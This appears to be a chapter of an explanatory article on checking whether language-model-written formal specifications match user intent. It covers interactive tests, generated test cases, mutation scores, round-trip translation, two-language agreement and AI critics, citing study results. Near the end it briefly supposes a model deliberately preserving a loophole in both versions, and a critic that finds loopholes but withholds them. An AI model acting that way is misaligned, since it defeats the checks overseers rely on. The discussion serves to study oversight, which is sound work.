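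Suppose the secretary also wants "Ann Lee" and "Lee, Ann" to count as the same person. All 16 candidates treat them as different names, so no question based on the candidates' disagreements will raise the issue. The secretary answers four questions truthfully and gets a wrong specification without any warning. A mistaken answer would also go unnoticed, because one candidate still remains at the end. If each answer is right 95% of the time, all four are right only 81% of the time.

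Questions from another source can help with both problems. For example, if the tool also ran the chosen specification on the club's real membership list, the secretary might notice that Ann Lee appears twice.

TiCoder applies this procedure to candidate programs. In its small user study, it roughly doubled how often developers judged AI-written code correctly. Lahiri adds that most participants preferred working with it, and that the tests they approved could still catch later changes that broke the agreed behaviour.

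TiCoder uses the user's own answers as a proxy for intent. They are about as direct as a proxy can be, but they cover only the questions the system generates.

### Test cases written by a language model

A language model can also decide which results are right. This saves the user more work, but it replaces the user's reading of the request with the model's. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with Alloy, a language that describes a system as sets of objects and the relations between them. An Alloy test case is a small, complete example of such a system, such as one student enrolled in one course. A positive test is an example that the requirement permits, and a negative test is one that it forbids.

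In one experiment, GPT-5 was asked to write three positive and three negative tests for each of 43 requirements from four teaching examples. When the prompt included several sample tests, 96% of the 258 results were valid, meaning they ran and agreed with a reference specification. Without samples, only 46% were valid, and most of the failures were syntax errors.

Cunha and Macedo then ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written over the years.

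| Tests per requirement | Wrong specifications missed, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38.1% |
| 4 | 17.0% |
| 6 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 6.4% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the tests work, because they exclude every requirement for which GPT-5 produced an invalid test. Even so, ten tests caught all the wrong specifications for only 5 of the 35 remaining requirements.

One of the requirements was "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5 wrote a positive test with an enrolled student and a negative test with an enrolled professor who was not a student. The students' most common mistake was to write that professors are never enrolled, which passes both tests. But in this example, a person can be both a professor and a student, or neither. A positive test with an enrolled person who is both would expose the mistake, and so would a negative test with an enrolled person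 who is neither.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. Cunha and Macedo searched all the small worlds and found that, for most requirements, four tests could catch every wrong specification in their collection. They could find these tests only because they already had the wrong specifications. They think a human expert without that collection would find it extremely difficult or impossible to choose such tests.

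GPT-5 also misread some requirements. Over three runs, 14 of its tests contradicted the reference specification, and 9 of these concerned the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues". In those 9 tests, "colleagues" meant all other professors, which is also how many students had read it. The reference specification counts only professors who teach a course together. Cunha and Macedo consider this the reasonable reading because the other one would stop professors from enrolling as students. A real university might have meant either. A student who misread the rule as GPT-5 did would have seen the wrong specification pass its tests.

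### Right results and altered results

Tests can also score a specification if somebody supplies inputs with results known to be right. The specification must accept these results, and its score is the share of altered results that it rejects. Typical alterations are dropping an item from a list and changing a number. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses a verifier for both checks, so the procedure doesn't need a program that implements the specification.

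The lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] share the elements 4 and 5. The faulty specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" accepts this result. It rejects an altered result containing only 6, because 6 isn't in the second list. But it also accepts an incomplete result containing only 4 or only 5. Its score was 0.6.

Another specification with the same label was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. For 3, 10, 4 the answer is 7. The specification required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would also accept 8 or 1,000. Random changes to the correct result raise it about half the time, so this flaw should lower the score to about 0.5.

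A perfect specification can score below 1, because an altered result is sometimes acceptable. For example, if the order of shared elements doesn't matter, changing 4, 5 to 5, 4 is not an error. In Lahiri's data, most of the specifications people had called strong scored above 0.66 and the weak ones scored below it. The tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications at the time, partly because of problems reading some of the files.

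Here the supplied results stand in for intent, and they can be wrong. One specification for cubing a number failed because whoever copied the tests had entered 25 as the cube of 5. A person could spot that at once, but a wrong result for a tax calculation would be harder to notice. The alterations also need to resemble mistakes that people or machines make. Changing a number at random won't show that a specification ignores leap years unless the tests include a leap year.

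Examples with known results are useful while a machine is still writing the specification. In *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026), a language model writes the specification in small parts, and a solver checks each part against the user's examples. In one task, a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must decide whether a single bomb can destroy all the walls in a field. The user's example is a field with one cell, numbered (1, 1). A draft definition of a valid position counted from 0, which made (1, 1) invalid. The solver could reject this draft before the model had defined what the bomb destroys, because no such definition could make the specification satisfy the example. Without the example, nothing in the procedure would have contradicted the draft. Lee and Heo report that Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.81 times as many correct specifications on programming problems as methods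 that write the whole specification at once.

### Properties that should hold for every input

In property-based testing, a person states something that should be true for every input, and software checks it on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out the correct result for each one. For shared elements, comparing a list with itself should return every number in it. The faulty specification fails this test immediately, because it allows an empty result when both lists are 1, 2, 3. Cunha and Macedo likewise recommend checking a specification's expected consequences, even those that look trivial, alongside test cases.

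The properties are a substitute for the user's full intent. Each is a small specification that somebody has to judge, but a property is often one line long, and a person may find it easier to think of several than to write one complete definition. Like any list, the properties can be incomplete. A user who doesn't think about repeated numbers, for example, won't write a property about them.

Random inputs also tend to miss rare failures. If a specification goes wrong on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of including such a case. A solver can sometimes do better by searching for a violation directly.

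### Translating a specification back into plain language

People who can't read formal notation can have a language model translate a specification back into plain language, then compare the translation with the original request. They are then using the request, and their understanding of it, as a proxy for intent. This works better if the model hasn't seen the request, because otherwise it may repeat what the user wanted and overlook what the formula means.

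Even an accurate translation can mislead. The temporal-logic formula about the pump becomes "the pump runs until the tank is full", which can be misread in the same way as the formula. A useful translation would add that the pump may keep running afterwards, so the translator has to anticipate the misunderstanding. Translation also can't reveal a requirement missing from both the request and the specification. If neither mentions backups for a login system, comparing them won't show that backups were left out.

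Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, also used language models for the comparison. Grok 4 translated specifications into plain language, and Claude 4 judged whether the translations were faithful. Claude accepted 83% of the translations on a set that had already passed other checks. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that Grok translates well, but the figure reflects only one model's judgments of another's output.

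In a stricter version that needs no reader, a model translates the specification into plain language and then back into logic, and a solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the results of a reference program and rejected the wrong results of faulty programs. With the small model GPT-5.4 mini on difficult programming problems, 9% of all drafts were correct, compared with 11% of those that passed the check. With Qwen3.6-Flash in its reasoning mode on easier problems, the figures were 42% and 71%.

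The round trip probably removes drafts that the model has trouble interpreting. But a good translator returns a wrong specification unchanged if it is clear, and the round trip doesn't use the user's request after the first draft.

### Using the program as the standard

Another automatic check compares the specification with a program that a model wrote for the same request. An ordinary proof shows that the specification allows everything the program does. Zeng and colleagues also require a proof that the program does everything the specification allows, and they call the combined check the equivalence score. Passing it means that the specification allows exactly the behaviours the program produces.

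In one example, a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, the specification allows any number from 3 up, while the program returns 5. The verifier cannot prove that every allowed result equals the program's result, so the specification fails.

The score helped reveal faults that people had missed. Zeng and colleagues applied it to 50 programs whose expert-written specifications other researchers had used as a standard of correctness. An earlier review had found fault with 10% of them. The score led to nine more programs with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code. One specification, for swapping the first and last items of an array, did not require the array's length to stay the same.

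The score treats the program as the intended behavior, so it cannot detect a mistake that the program and the specification share. For example, a model asked for the larger of two numbers could write a program that always returns the first, with a specification that requires exactly that. The two would be equivalent but wrong. When Zeng and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on new problems, the best model produced an equivalent pair for only 2.65% of the problems, and these pairs often solved a simplified version of the task. This is why they add the translation into plain language as a second step.

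The score also penalises specifications that deliberately leave a choice open. If a user doesn't care about the order of the shared elements, a good specification allows several results even though the program returns only one.

### How well language models write specifications

All these checks would matter less if language models usually wrote good specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the models received a description and working code, and had to write a specification for the proof assistant Rocq. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that the specification accepted each of several hundred correct results, and tried to prove the same for ten wrong ones. A specification passed if Gemini

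 proved that it accepted every correct result and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones.

| Writer | Specifications that compiled | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 1% |
| Human experts | not reported | 30% |

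The experts in the last row had several years of experience and reviewed one another's work, so far more than 30% of their specifications were probably right. Most of them failed because Gemini couldn't complete the proofs. The best model's 28% therefore doesn't show that 72% of its specifications were wrong, or that it writes them nearly as well as the experts. The clearest failures are the specifications that didn't compile, which a compiler catches automatically.

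The models also had the advantage of seeing working code, which real specification writers often lack. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, so the percentages are better for comparing methods of measurement than for judging what AI can do now.

Yang and colleagues also tried to prove human and machine specifications equivalent. For 29 problems, both specifications had passed the tests. Gemini proved nine of these pairs equivalent and proved one direction of the equivalence for three more. The researchers inspected those three pairs and found that they were equivalent too, so a failed equivalence proof is weak evidence that two specifications differ.

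Dai and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having a solver check individual results. On an extended version of the same problems, 18% to 42% of drafts from small, fast models were correct. These models are weaker than the best available, but a company might well choose them to write thousands of specifications cheaply.

### Accepting a specification when two versions agree

Dai and colleagues show that when single drafts of a specification are unreliable, producing several and keeping the most common one can also fail. In one task, the correct answer is the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 drafts from Qwen3.6-Flash, five were correct, but eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, so the most common draft was wrong. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1 (counting from 0), but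 that draft would also accept −1.

Dai and colleagues tried to stop the model from repeating itself by making it write in two languages. Software builds both languages from fragments of the model's first drafts, but cuts the drafts in different places for each. For example, one language might have "if p, then" as a single building block, while the other has separate blocks for "if … then" and for p. Both can express every draft, but the same statement has a different structure in each. The model writes ten specifications in each language, and the system accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

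The table gives averages over three model settings. The easier problems come from a test set called HumanEval+ and the harder ones from LiveCodeBench.

| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct (easier / harder) | Problems with an accepted specification (easier / harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every draft | 32% / 19% | not reported |
| Round trip through plain language | 49% / 28% | 65% / 52% |
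| Choose the most common draft | 52% / 43% | 73% / 49% |
| Agreement between two languages | 60% / 57% | 30% / 9% |

Dai and colleagues report that, compared with the best other method for each model, the share of correct specifications rose by a relative 12.0% (about 5 percentage points) on the easier set and 42.9% (about 14 points) on the harder one. But around four in ten accepted specifications still failed the tests, and on the harder set the method accepted no specification for 91% of the problems.

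Rejecting every draft is often right, because only 39% of the easier problems and 13% of the harder ones had a correct specification among the first drafts. Methods that accepted a specification for half the problems were therefore bound to accept many wrong ones. Dai and colleagues point out that rejecting every draft leaves the task unresolved, while accepting a wrong specification can let a faulty program pass verification.

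Disagreement can also show where a request is unclear. Another task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't specify the answer when the second input word is empty. For that case, eight of ten specifications in one language required "false", while all ten in the other required "true". The results from either language alone would have suggested that the answer was clear. Comparing them revealed a short question for the user that more voting could not have answered.

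### What agreement is worth when errors are shared

The two-language method does not involve checking with the user. It uses agreement between the model's two outputs as a proxy for what the user intended, so it is less useful the more often the model makes the same mistake in both.

Suppose each of two formalizations is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. If half of those double errors coincide, the two agree on a wrong specification in 2% of cases. The chance that an agreed specification is wrong is then

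0.02 / (0.64 + 0.02) ≈ 3%.

If the errors are fully shared, the two formalizations always agree, and an agreed specification is wrong 20% of the time, the same as for a single formalization. If the two share half of their errors and make the rest independently, an agreed specification is still wrong about 13% of the time.

Agreement between two formalizations is also weaker evidence that they are correct when errors are common. Suppose each is wrong 60% of the time, independently, and they make the same mistake in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong. Both are right in 16% of cases and both make the same mistake in 9%, so they agree in 25% of cases, and 36% of the agreed specifications are wrong. This helps explain how a strict method can still accept many faulty specifications.

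Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong formalizations were equivalent. Using two languages lowered the rate from 25% to 22% on the easier problems and from 10% to 6% on the harder ones. The modest reduction is not surprising, since both versions come from one model and the same first drafts. Most of the wrong specifications the method accepted were for problems where none of those drafts was correct.

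Models from different developers might share fewer errors, but they learn from much of the same text. The word "colleagues" misled both GPT-5 and many students, so people and models can share mistakes too. A model that acts to preserve a loophole can write the same one into both versions, and estimates of independence based on unintentional mistakes would then be irrelevant.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in a specification and reports them. For the faulty specification of shared elements, it could propose the empty list as a result for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. A solver can confirm that the specification allows this result, and the user can quickly see that it is wrong. Neither check requires trusting the critic, so even a hostile critic is useful when it reports a real loophole.

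Critics can also point out subjects that a specification never mentions, which is valuable because people find it hard to think of missing requirements unaided. If a critic notes that a login specification doesn't cover backups, the owner of the computer can probably confirm that this matters, though no solver can.

A user learns much less when a critic reports nothing than when it reports a loophole. Suppose 10% of specifications have a loophole and the critic never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance that the specification still has a loophole depends on what share of loopholes the critic detects.

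| Share of loopholes the critic reports | Chance of a loophole when it reports nothing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| None | 10% |

The last row covers both a critic that can't find loopholes and one that finds them all but doesn't report them. In either case, the user sees no loopholes reported.

Yang and colleagues note that if a model proves that a specification accepts a wrong result, the specification is certainly too weak. If the model finds no proof, either the specification rejects that result or the model wasn't good enough to find the proof. Their own test has this ambiguity, because a specification passed if Gemini didn't prove that it accepted a wrong result. Gemini did not have to prove that the specification rejected it. Of the 107 specifications that had accepted every right result, none failed on the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which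 pass many positive tests are usually tight. That is plausible, since Gemini had just completed very similar proofs for the right results, but a critic that missed loopholes would have produced the same figures.

Developers can estimate a critic's ability to find faults by planting some. For example, they could delete a clause from each of 100 specifications they trust and count how many deletions the critic reports. This works less well for testing whether the critic is willing to report what it finds, because a critic that recognises the planted faults could report all of them and still not report a real one. People also have to think of the faults they plant, so success with those may not carry over to the strange cases that people overlook.

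A critic that is a different model from the writer is less likely to miss the same problems or have an incentive to protect the writer's work. Rewarding the critic for each confirmed loophole encourages it to report what it finds, but can also encourage trivial objections. A user who has to read 200 objections to find the ten that matter may start dismissing them without much thought.

### What remains for the person

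A person still has to say which behaviours are acceptable. Machines can find the behaviours worth asking about, and may cut thousands of possible questions to a few, but they cannot settle questions such as whether an empty word counts or who a professor's colleagues are. If a set of correct results, a list of properties or the original request is used in place of the person's answers, the person has to approve that too. A mistake in it affects every check that relies on it.

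Having a machine write a second specification for comparison saves the judge less work than it seems to. A judge who writes the second version can compare the first with their own understanding. If a machine writes it, the judge learns only whether two machine-written texts agree, and still needs a reason to believe that one of them is right.

Even a single behaviour can be hard to judge. Anyone can check whether 4 and 5 are the shared elements of two short lists, but deciding whether an assistant should have recommended aspirin takes medical knowledge, and a plan for running a power grid may have thousands of steps with consequences that nobody can predict by reading it. For such systems, people's answers may be unreliable even when a tool selects the right question to put to them.

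The user must also decide when to stop checking. Suppose a tool draws 300 behaviours at random from those a specification allows, and the user correctly judges them all acceptable. If 1% of the allowed behaviours were unacceptable, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the user can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. That might be good enough for a program whose behaviour resembles the random sample. It gives little assurance about a machine that searches for the allowed behaviour that uses the fewest resources, because the search may select an unacceptable one even if such behaviours are rare.
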